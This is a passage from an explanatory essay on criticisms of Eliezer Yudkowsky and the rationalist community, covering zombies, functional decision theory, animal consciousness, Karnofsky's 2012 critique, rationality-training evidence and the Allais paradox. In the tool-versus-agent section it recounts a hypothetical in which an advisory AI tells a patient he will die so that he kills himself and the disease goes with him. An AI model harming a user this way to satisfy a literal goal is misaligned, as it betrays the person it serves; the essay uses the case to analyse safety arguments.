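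Yudkowsky had already told Chalmers that he thought Z and E entail each other. If consciousness helps make a neuron fire, a world without consciousness is missing one of the causes, and its zombies write philosophy papers "for literally no reason". The Casper story doesn't fully answer this, because the copied world needs a new law to produce Casper's effects. One of Adelstein's readers objected that a zombie world is supposed to have the same laws as ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concedes that interactionists have to define zombies more loosely, so that events with nonphysical causes in us have physical causes in zombies. It also cites the philosopher John Perry, who argued in 2001 that the zombie idea presupposes epiphenomenalism. Adelstein wrote that no publishing academic philosopher could equate the two views, but Perry had published something very close to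 that.

Yudkowsky misdescribed his opponents. He told readers that "epiphenomenalism" was the standard term for the conclusion of the zombie argument, and linked to an encyclopedia entry to show that he wasn't attacking a straw man. The entry states that the possibility of zombies does not entail epiphenomenalism. He had some excuse, since he quotes a passage from Chalmers's 1996 book in which Chalmers says that the explanation of his own claims about consciousness is independent of consciousness. But if he thought that accepting the possibility of zombies led to epiphenomenalism, he needed to argue for it in the essay, and he did so only after Chalmers complained. His 2023 reply to Adelstein is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2008. He said he had never meant that philosophers openly draw this conclusion, only that they are confused about what the thought experiment shows.

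Philosophers who joined the discussion criticized Yudkowsky less harshly than Adelstein did. One, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, agreed that Yudkowsky was mistaken but called the error subtle and reported seeing far worse confusion in undergraduate essays. The commenter added that many philosophers of mind do think zombies lead to epiphenomenalism, given some plausible further assumptions. Adelstein conceded that he had exaggerated in saying that no undergraduate would make the mistake.

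*Zombies! Zombies?* also objects that failing to see a contradiction is weak evidence that there isn't one, a point Chalmers's reply doesn't address. Someone who has checked only 3, 5 and 7 may see nothing wrong with the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Many physicalists reject the zombie argument at this step or one close to it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, more respondents thought zombies conceivable but impossible than thought them possible. A slight majority favoured physicalism, and about a third rejected it.

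Yudkowsky's conclusion is common among professional philosophers, but his certainty is harder to defend. Adelstein quotes him as saying that people who have some doubt about physicalism won't be able to follow his reasoning on other subjects, and that he gives no weight to the opinions of people who endorse zombies when they disagree with him. He was judging other people's competence by their answer to a question on which a third of philosophers disagree with him.

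### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

Adelstein's next example starts from a puzzle about two boxes. Box B contains $1,000, and box A contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take box A alone or both boxes. A very good predictor has already guessed your choice and put the million in box A only if she expected you to take that box alone.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Those who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Those who take both average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it favours one box, and would do so even if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time.

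Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and your choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. If the million is there with probability *p*, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a related argument in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, in which a friend who has looked inside box A would want you to take both boxes, whatever she saw.

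Yudkowsky worked out a third theory with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they say an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If the predictor worked out your choice by running the same function, the function's output determines both what you do and what she put in the box, much as two calculators given the same sum must show the same answer. So you should take one box.

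Functional decision theory doesn't always agree with evidential decision theory. In another standard puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. An evidential theorist abstains, because choosing to smoke is evidence of having the lesion. A functional theorist smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that functional decision theory does better than both causal and evidential decision theory in a puzzle about a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who reads people well will rescue him only if she expects him to pay her once they reach town. Once there, he gains nothing by paying, so an agent who reconsiders at that point won't pay. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert.

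Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors, who had already asked for one round of revisions, rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that some of the theory's advice is insane. Suppose a blackmailer will keep a secret that would ruin you in return for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who pays, and nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz objects that "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you have already received the demand.

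The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* partly because many rationalists take the theory very seriously and academic decision theorists mostly don't. He offers a more extreme case, in which you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, while the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box, and she left a note explaining this. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box.

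Defenders reply that the critics are judging one act in isolation, when the theory is a way to choose policies. Before the predictor makes her guess, a policy of going left carries a 1 in 10^24 chance of death, while a policy of going right almost certainly costs $100. Going left is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than 10^26 dollars, which is far more than all the wealth in the world. The bomb case describes the one time in a trillion trillion when that policy turns out badly. Similarly, someone known to refuse blackmail will very rarely lose their reputation and will otherwise be left alone.

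Adelstein accepts much of this. In a long exchange with one defender, he agreed that people who follow the theory would do better over a lifetime of meeting accurate predictors, and that anyone designing an AI to face such predictors should make it take one box. He denied that this makes it rational to reach for a bomb you can see. They agreed on nearly every payoff but disagreed about which question a theory of rational choice should answer. Schwarz also admits that his blackmail case is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

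Schwarz's other objections are harder to dismiss. He doubts that functional decision theory would always win even as a design for an agent, since somebody might punish its followers. In one case, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you think your father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory advised against children, you would probably not exist, so it advises you to have them and be miserable. One defender answered that no real father reasons exactly as his child does. This weakens the example, but it also shows how much the theory's advice depends on when two people count as running the same function. Schwarz adds that a designer could get most of the benefits by building a causal decision theorist with enough pride to refuse blackmail whatever the consequences.

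Schwarz's most technical complaint is that the theory is unfinished. To use it, an agent has to ask what would happen if a mathematical function gave an answer that it doesn't in fact give. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so logic alone can't settle what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this as an open problem and offer no general method for solving it. Schwarz also wanted a proof of the kind its rivals have, deriving the theory from basic rules of consistent preference.

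Functional decision theory is unfinished and has some repellent consequences, but that does not make it an egregious mistake. In the PhilPapers survey, more philosophers would take two boxes than one, but neither group was a majority. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein later defended the theory in the Journal of Philosophy, a leading journal in the field. Adelstein called the theory the weakest of his three examples and was about 95% confident that it is wrong.

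### Pigs and the inner listener

Yudkowsky believes that a mind has to model itself in some way to have any experiences. He wrote in a Facebook thread that a pig has processes like those that people feel as emotions, but "without the reflective self-awareness that creates someone to listen". He thinks the same is true of nearly all other animals.

Most scientists who have expressed a view disagree, at least about mammals. Adelstein summarises two papers on the evidence. Jaak Panksepp compared brains and behaviour across species and found that other mammals share the ancient brain regions involved in human emotions, and react in similar ways when those regions are active. Animals also seek out the drugs that people become addicted to, so reliably that researchers can use animal studies to predict which drugs will be addictive. Seth, Baars and Edelman looked at what distinguishes conscious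 from unconscious states in people. When people are awake, fast, irregular, low-amplitude activity spreads across the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This activity is absent under anaesthesia or in a deep coma. Other mammals have the same structures and show the same pattern.

Yudkowsky hadn't read this research when he dismissed it. He guessed that it would show some brain area lighting up in sad people and then point out that pigs have the area too. If that were all, his reply would be good Bayesian reasoning, because his theory also predicts that pigs have the machinery of emotion, so finding it can't count much against him. But his guess doesn't cover the second paper, which is about the difference between being conscious and being unconscious. And if evidence from brains can't distinguish between the theories, he needed another reason to prefer his own. He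 gave none in the thread beyond saying that nobody had shown him a better theory or a new problem with his.

The philosopher David Pearce objected that some of the most intense human experiences, such as blind panic in a fire, come when people have stopped reflecting on themselves. If experience requires reflection, the experience of panic ought to fade as panic takes over. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't totally sure that people in unreflective states are conscious. He said he gave serious thought to the possibility that he himself is conscious only when he wonders whether he is, though he didn't think it the most likely one. He also said it wouldn't surprise him much if children developed an inner listener at the age of six. Even so, a theory that lets its defenders reclassify panic as unconscious whenever panic counts against it is close to the kind of belief he warns about in his own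 essays, one compatible with every observation.

Some specialists have held similar views. Peter Carruthers used to argue that animals lack consciousness because they can't think about their own thoughts, though he has since changed his mind. Daniel Dennett sometimes seemed to say much the same in the 1990s. They were a small minority, and in the PhilPapers survey a large majority of respondents thought cats are conscious.

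Adelstein is 92% confident that almost all mammals are conscious, 60% for most fish and 30% for insects. These figures leave some chance that Yudkowsky is partly right, so Adelstein's complaint is mainly about Yudkowsky's confidence. Rob Wiblin, who took part in the thread, said more calmly that nobody knows what causes consciousness, so Yudkowsky should have said that he was uncertain. This is the strongest of the three examples because Yudkowsky set aside a body of evidence after imagining what was in it, and criticizing him for that doesn't require taking a side in an old philosophical dispute.

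Adelstein also thinks the mistake has done harm, because he has heard people give Yudkowsky's opinion as their reason for eating meat. Some commenters agreed, while others doubted that a few old Facebook comments could have had so much influence. Philosophers in general are divided on the question. In the 2020 survey, 48% thought it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances and 45% did not.

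### How far the examples reach

LessWrong readers downvoted the post, but many accepted part of it. Several wrote that Yudkowsky is often overconfident and sometimes wrong, but that none of the three cases showed him to be *egregiously* wrong. Some thought he was right about zombies or decision theory. One commenter had expected a list of failed predictions, such as a claim (invented for the example) that Russia's government would collapse within 90 days, and suggested adding "About Metaphysics" to the title. Another would have preferred an error about carpentry, where people can find out who is right.

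Others said that Adelstein had picked his cases, and hand-picked cases are weak evidence that someone is "frequently" wrong. Suppose a writer has taken a position on a hundred disputed questions and is right about ninety of them. A critic looking for three errors will find them, but three questions drawn at random would all be errors less than once in a thousand tries. Readers need to know how the critic chose the sample to tell a careless thinker from a careful one who has written a great deal.

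Adelstein replied that he hadn't searched for errors. He had checked Yudkowsky on the controversial subjects he knew something about, and found him badly wrong well over half the time. That is a fairer way to choose subjects than looking for mistakes, and it included decision theory, which Yudkowsky regards as his main field. But Adelstein rejects physicalism and leans towards taking both boxes, so he counts Yudkowsky's opposite opinions as mistakes. A physicalist who takes one box might judge Yudkowsky right on two of the three subjects.

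Yudkowsky made a similar inference in his own defence. He declined to reply in detail to Adelstein's post because it opened with personal attacks, but he answered its first points, claimed to have refuted them, and told readers to treat this as evidence that the rest would be no better. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's errors are evidence about the rest of his work, though how strong that evidence is depends on how similar the subjects are.

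In both the zombie and pig cases, Yudkowsky was sure that his opponents had nothing better to say than what he imagined them saying, and he could be doing the same with AI sceptics. That habit makes his account of other people's arguments less reliable, so a reader who knows the sceptics only through his descriptions has good reason to read them directly. It is weaker evidence against his own conclusions, since he misdescribed Chalmers while defending a position that about half of philosophers hold. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe because Yudkowsky does has reason to become less confident, but the pig case should matter little to someone who has checked the argument.

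Adelstein says almost nothing about AI because he doesn't consider it his field. But he quotes Jacob Cannell, a critic with a background in neuroscience and graphics programming, who thinks Yudkowsky misunderstands the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. If the brain is already near that limit, machines have less room to be more efficient. Yudkowsky replied that the brain can't be near the limit, because each signal at a synapse moves thousands of molecules and ions that the cell then has to pump back. Adelstein admitted that he didn't know what the Landauer limit was. He had cited Cannell because Cannell seemed to know what he was talking about, and he had once come to believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in the same way.

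## Karnofsky's 2012 challenge and whether rationality training works

Someone who finds Yudkowsky's essays convincing may still want outside evidence that he reasons unusually well. Holden Karnofsky asked for such evidence in May 2012. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people kept asking it to evaluate the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong, Karnofsky advised against donating. He nonetheless took the subject of AI seriously. Two years earlier, GiveWell (2010) had published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion.

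### The request for evidence

Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he thought they discussed rationality without demonstrating it, just as sensible essays on what makes a good basketball player wouldn't show that the writer could play. He thought better evidence would be a successful business, a prestigious award, a clear innovation, or wealth and power. He saw little of this among the institute's staff and supporters, and suspected that their belief in their own superior rationality was wishful thinking. He also thought the belief did harm, because when outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its supporters could blame the outsiders' reasoning instead of improving the arguments.

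The institute's management added to Karnofsky's doubts. The institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, conceded much of this criticism. In a comment under the post, he listed improvements he and others had made, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, and said they all came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that the obstacle to many of these tasks had been "a gap in general rationality", not a lack of money.

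In his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser disputed the use of success as a measure of rationality, arguing that rationality, as psychologists measure it, is only a weak predictor of success. Karnofsky answered that he would expect it to be a strong predictor among people as privileged as most of the institute's supporters. A commenter suggested that the two had different failings in mind. Psychologists study the errors that are easiest to expose, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence a guess about how many African countries belong to the United Nations, which hardly ever makes anyone's life go wrong. Readers of LessWrong might be good at avoiding such errors and still be bad at running an organisation.

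### The objections to the argument about AI

The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit human values. Karnofsky imagined that it had designed such an AI, written a seemingly airtight proof of its safety, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was extremely hard. Karnofsky was more pessimistic on this point than many people who worry about AI, and he objected that the institute's plan was itself dangerous.

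He thought it would be safer to build tools than agents. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best route and then drive it. Karnofsky argued that practically all software can run as a tool, and that a very capable tool could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing on this possibility.

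Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "just make suggestions" sounds safe only because it is in English. Someone has to turn it into mathematics, and that takes the same expertise as building a safe agent. A tool capable enough to matter would also propose things that people can't check, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer. Designing the tool to choose its explanations by their effect on the user creates other problems, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a reader's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon because it predicts, correctly, that he will then kill himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

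Yudkowsky added that much software already acts without human approval, from stability control in cars to high-frequency trading, because waiting for a person would be too slow. A systems administrator commented under Karnofsky's post that once one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer. Karnofsky was right that very useful question-answering systems could come first. Companies initially offered language models as chatbots, but soon also began using them as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

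Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario relied on more assumptions than it seemed to. Specialised AI might change the world so much that a theory of friendliness from 2012 would be useless. Or programmers might make AI helpful while making it intelligent, since they already judged programs like Siri by how well they helped people. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wasn't betting on one design and wanted a team of experts who could tell which research would remain relevant. Karnofsky seems to have been half right. Developers train today's models with methods that owe little to the institute's early mathematics, but they still worry about whether a model's goals are the ones they intended.

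### One calculation or many perspectives

Karnofsky explained his general approach two years later in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). The word "sequence" is unrelated to Yudkowsky's Sequences, although Karnofsky later said he had people from that community in mind when he wrote on this theme. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the world, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers several perspectives, such as a calculation, the opinion of experts and the record of similar projects. The less reliable a perspective is, the less it can influence the decision, however large the numbers it produces.

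His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. He gives no figures for the benefits, so suppose that $1,000 for vaccines saves 0.2 lives, that $1,000 for the research raises the chance of colonisation by one in ten billion, and that colonisation would be worth 10^15 lives. The expected benefit of the research is then 100,000 lives. Karnofsky imagines a careful donor who halves the figure for vaccines twice, because of doubts about the evidence and the organisation, which leaves 0.05 lives. The donor cuts the figure for the research by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95%, because of speculative guesswork, a weaker organisation, unfavourable expert opinion and the poor record of such projects. That leaves 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 12.5 lives, which is still 250 times the figure for vaccines.

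A cluster thinker might give the calculation 10% of the weight, because it is very uncertain, and 30% each to expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar projects. The vaccines then win by 90 to 10. If somebody argues that colonisation is worth a million times more, the sequence thinker's ratio rises to 250 million to 1, but the cluster thinker still chooses the vaccines.

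One badly wrong estimate can ruin a conclusion that depends on a sequence of probabilities. Karnofsky cites Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which depends on ten premises that Hanson rates at 50% to 80% each. At 65% each, the probability that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If one of them should have been rated at one in 100,000, that probability falls to about two in ten million. Karnofsky also argues that successful forecasters tend to combine several models, and that people who know their judgement is impaired, by drink for example, should distrust any chain of reasoning that recommends something extreme.

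But he thought the world needed more sequence thinking. It makes assumptions visible, so others can dispute them, and it can lead to true conclusions that experts and common sense have missed. He admitted that he had resisted several important ideas, including some about global catastrophes, because he took them for naive chains of logic and didn't realise how much work had gone into them. He advised using sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

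In the debate under Muehlhauser's reply, one participant warned against confusing large consequences with low probability. Global warming has enormous consequences, but it was never an unlikely idea, since standard physics implies that carbon dioxide traps heat. A cluster thinker can accept this, because Karnofsky limits the weight of uncertain arguments without declaring them improbable. A different weakness of his method is that it relies on expert opinion as a guide to the arguments one hasn't thought of, which works only if the experts have thought about the question.

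### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had gone from sceptic to advocate on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives a longer history. In 2012 he had assumed that every important question has a community of experts. Since hardly any experts endorsed the institute's arguments, he inferred that they had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them. He guessed that the main objection concerned the difference between tools and agents.

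He started to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the risks or feared looking unserious, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same arguments as the institute, but more carefully. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with ours was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden objections didn't exist.

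He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and he thought this might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. The institute had become better organised too. He concluded that no academic field was the recognised source of expertise on these risks, and that it was not clear anyone had thought about them more than Bostrom or the institute's staff.

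This is a good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against the risk. It is a weaker reason to think the risk is large, because an argument that experts haven't examined may still contain a mistake they would find. Karnofsky didn't claim certainty, and said he still had sympathy for people who held his old view. He acknowledged that his social circle had changed and that he shared a house with a colleague with close ties to effective altruists, who aim to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. He considered this a minor influence.

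The evidence Karnofsky had asked for in 2012 played only a modest part. He came to credit the community with more accomplishments than he had expected, but one of the main ones was drawing attention to AI risk early. That counts as good judgement only if the risk is real, so it isn't independent evidence that the community judged the risk correctly. Tests with known answers would provide better evidence.

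### Which of the psychology survived

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences just before psychology's replication crisis. From about 2011, researchers who repeated well-known experiments with more participants often failed to get the original results. If the biases described in the essays had also failed to replicate, there would be little point in training people to avoid them.

Anchoring, the pull of a recently considered number on people's estimates, has replicated very well. In the original experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimates were 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated tests of 13 published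 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Its four anchoring questions all produced clear effects, larger than in the study they were taken from. The project also confirmed that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost, though this effect was only about half its original size.

The evidence on the conjunction fallacy is good but less uniform, because how often people make the mistake depends on the story. In the best-known version, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Tversky and Kahneman found that 85% of 142 students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In 2021, Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, with 1,032 participants, of a later experiment on the fallacy. They found the effect for Linda but not for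 a second character called James.

Some claims about priming, the effect of an earlier stimulus on later thoughts or behaviour, have replicated better than others. Yudkowsky's basic example in the Sequences is that people recognise the word "drink" faster if they have just seen "water", and psychologists can reproduce this easily. Attempts to replicate more dramatic claims have failed. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported two experiments, each with 30 participants, in which students who had unscrambled sentences containing words related to old age walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the test in 2012 with 120 participants and automatic timing, and the students didn't slow down. In a further experiment, participants slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. Many Labs tested whether a picture of the American flag made people more conservative,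 and whether a picture of money made them more favourable to the existing social order. It found practically no effect in either case.

These failures count against Yudkowsky's broad conclusion in 2007 that almost any irrelevant information can contaminate a judgement. A second Many Labs project, which covered 28 effects and had about 15,000 participants, tested whether a number in the background, such as the 97 in the name of a phone, pulls estimates towards it. It found almost no effect. A number seems to influence people's estimates only if they think about it, as they did with the wheel. Kahneman made a bigger mistake in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) when he told readers that they had no choice but to believe the priming results. In 2017 he admitted that he had relied too much on studies with too few participants.

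The biases that matter most for arguments about the future, such as overrating how likely detailed stories are, are among those that have held up. But evidence that a bias is real doesn't show that anyone can learn to avoid it.

### Tests of training

The best evidence that people can learn to judge better comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Between 2011 and 2015 it took part in forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short course on the outside view, updating on new evidence and averaging several estimates. Much of this material is also in the Sequences.

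The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the course, which took less than an hour, improved scores by 6% to 11% compared with the control group over four years of tournaments. A 10% improvement would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18.

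That is a useful gain from an hour of training, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to anything else. But the forecasters were keen volunteers who practised for months on questions that mostly had answers within a year. Nobody knows whether the gain carries over to questions about AI decades ahead. Superforecasters, the tournament's best performers, have been much less worried about AI's long-term risks than specialists in the subject.

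Other trials have targeted particular biases. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people either a training video or a computer game with personal feedback. On tests taken immediately afterwards, the game reduced bias by at least 32% and the video by at least 19%. Two months or more later, the reductions were still at least 24% and 19%. Since the tests covered the same biases as the lessons, people may simply have learned to recognise that kind of question. To address this, Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave 290 graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without telling them it concerned bias. Students whose timetable put the training before the case were 29% less likely to choose the biased solution than those trained afterwards.

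The rationalists' own attempt at training is the Center for Applied Rationality, which split off from the Singularity Institute in 2012 and had held about 60 workshops by early 2020. In its small randomised trial with 50 participants, those who attended a workshop became less neurotic and more confident in their ability to get things done, according to surveys of the participants and people close to them. In a later study, 135 people reported somewhat greater well-being, on average, about a year after a workshop than before it. This study had no control group, and people who sign up for a workshop may be about to change their lives anyway. Both studies mainly measured how people feel and behave, so they provide little evidence that the workshops made anyone's beliefs more accurate. The journalist Jennifer Kahn, who attended a workshop for the New York Times Magazine, found some of the techniques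 useful but criticised the groupthink and jargon.

### How LessWrong readers score

The Center added five questions about biases to the 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, which more than a thousand people answered. On all four questions that allowed a comparison, the readers showed less bias than participants in published research, although they still showed clear bias on two or three of them. Readers with closer ties to the community, such as those who had read more of the Sequences, did better on most of the questions, even after adjusting for measures of intelligence. These results are encouraging, but people who have read about anchoring may recognize an anchoring question, and people who already reason well may be more inclined to read hundreds of essays about reasoning.

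The surveys provide less evidence about calibration. Respondents in 2011 estimated when Newton published his *Principia* and gave their confidence that they were within 15 years of the right date. A single question is a poor test of calibration. If a thousand readers are each 70% sure and only 400 are right, they may be overconfident in general, or this particular date may mislead people. To tell the difference, researchers need many questions on different subjects. Scott Alexander has done something closer to this by publishing lists of predictions with probabilities and scoring them at the end of the year, but his scores measure the calibration of only one rationalist.

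### Whether rationalists win

Alexander had raised the question of practical results three years before Karnofsky did. In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), he distinguished the ordinary good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science from the additional techniques on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He granted that ordinary rationality brings huge benefits, but he could find hardly any evidence that the additional techniques made people more successful. He thought most people, himself included, were held back by failing to do what they had already decided to do.

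This was awkward for the community because Yudkowsky had defined rationality partly by its results. In a line that Karnofsky quoted against the institute, he warned readers to be suspicious whenever they called anyone a winner except the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

Some former enthusiasts, who call themselves postrationalists, rejected the idea that rationality leads to winning. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), by an anonymous critic of theirs, sets out their reasoning and accepts a good part of it. The writer Sonya Mann argues that true beliefs help people only where they act on those beliefs and suffer if they are wrong. Elsewhere, people do better to believe whatever is fashionable, and someone who follows the facts to an unpopular conclusion will be worse off. Competition also erodes any advantage. If an athlete finds a better way to train, rivals copy it,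 and a performance that won a gold medal in the 1950s wouldn't qualify today. The anonymous author calls "rationality is winning" one of the biggest mistakes in the Sequences, and compares it to a religion that promises its followers wealth and loses them when the wealth doesn't come.

Mann's argument is not evidence that the fashionable belief is *true*. But if she is right, Karnofsky's test is less informative than he thought, because people can have either success or accurate beliefs without the other. Open Philanthropy's longer account of his change of mind comes close to this point. By then he had spent more time with highly successful people, and found that they were often too busy to think carefully about subjects like AI risk, or had adapted their habits of thought to their own work. He now believed that long, careful thought about such a subject counted for more than a record of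 success elsewhere. He still believed that effective altruists gave too little weight to feedback, which is hard to get on a danger that nobody has yet seen.

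## Coherence arguments, from betting puzzles to AI goals

Karnofsky looked for evidence of rationality in what people had achieved. Yudkowsky also had a mathematical argument that rationality is beneficial, which doesn't depend on anyone's achievements. If a person's choices break certain rules, a series of trades can guarantee that they end up worse off by their own standards. Someone who follows the rules acts as though they were maximising a single quantity. Yudkowsky later used this argument to predict how an advanced AI would behave, and other AI risk researchers have disputed that inference for years.

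### The Allais paradox

In *The Allais Paradox*, from January 2008, Yudkowsky asks readers to choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Most people take the certain $24,000. He then offers a choice between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000, and most people choose the 33% chance of $27,000. When experimenters put both questions to the same people, a majority make both of these choices. The French economist Maurice Allais published the original puzzle in 1953.

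Each choice seems sensible on its own, but together they conflict with expected utility theory. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Let winning nothing have a utility of zero, and write u(24) and u(27) for the utilities of the two prizes. For someone who prefers the certain prize,

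u(24) > (33/34) × u(27).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × u(24) > 0.33 × u(27),

so this person should also prefer the 34% chance of $24,000. This holds whatever the utilities are, so it doesn't help to say that an extra $3,000 matters little to someone who already has $24,000.

Yudkowsky turns the conflict into a game. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends without a prize unless it shows 34 or less. At five past twelve, a switch determines whether the player gets $24,000 or a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts on the certain prize. Before noon the player has a 34% chance of $24,000, would rather have a 33% chance of $27,000, and pays a penny to move the switch. The die shows 12, so the game continues. The player now prefers the certain prize and pays another penny to move the switch back. The switch is where it started, and the player is two cents poorer.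 Philosophers call a scheme like this a money pump. Yudkowsky concludes that "[t]here is always a price for leaving the Bayesian Way."

Allais blamed the theory rather than the people. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) points out that prominent supporters of expected utility, including the statistician Leonard Savage, made the same choices. Savage decided on reflection that he had made a mistake.

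A player who sees the second offer coming can avoid the loss by paying the first penny and then leaving the switch alone, sticking to a plan that seemed best at the start. Under Yudkowsky's functional decision theory, the stranded hitchhiker pays the driver for much the same reason. The player could also keep the first penny, but would still like the switch to be on the gamble and might pay someone to lock it there.

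The player could also say that winning nothing after turning down a certain $24,000 feels worse than losing a game that was always a long shot. If these are different outcomes, the two choices don't conflict. In his fullest account of the subject, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky grants that people may value such feelings. He doubts that a minute of feeling certain is worth giving up a good chance of several million dollars, the prize in the 2017 version of the puzzle. His doubt is sensible, but whether the choices are inconsistent still depends on how one describes the outcomes.

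### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit expected utility theory. Their theorem has four axioms and applies to lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
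- Independence: an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the alternative is Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The common choices in the Allais paradox violate independence. The theorem places no limits on what the agent values, and the agent need not calculate anything.

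Losing money is not part of the theorem either. It comes from separate arguments for the axioms. To argue for transitivity, Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Given a slice of mushroom pizza, he pays a penny to exchange it for pineapple. He then accepts a free swap for onion and another for mushroom, which leaves him with the slice he started with and one penny less.

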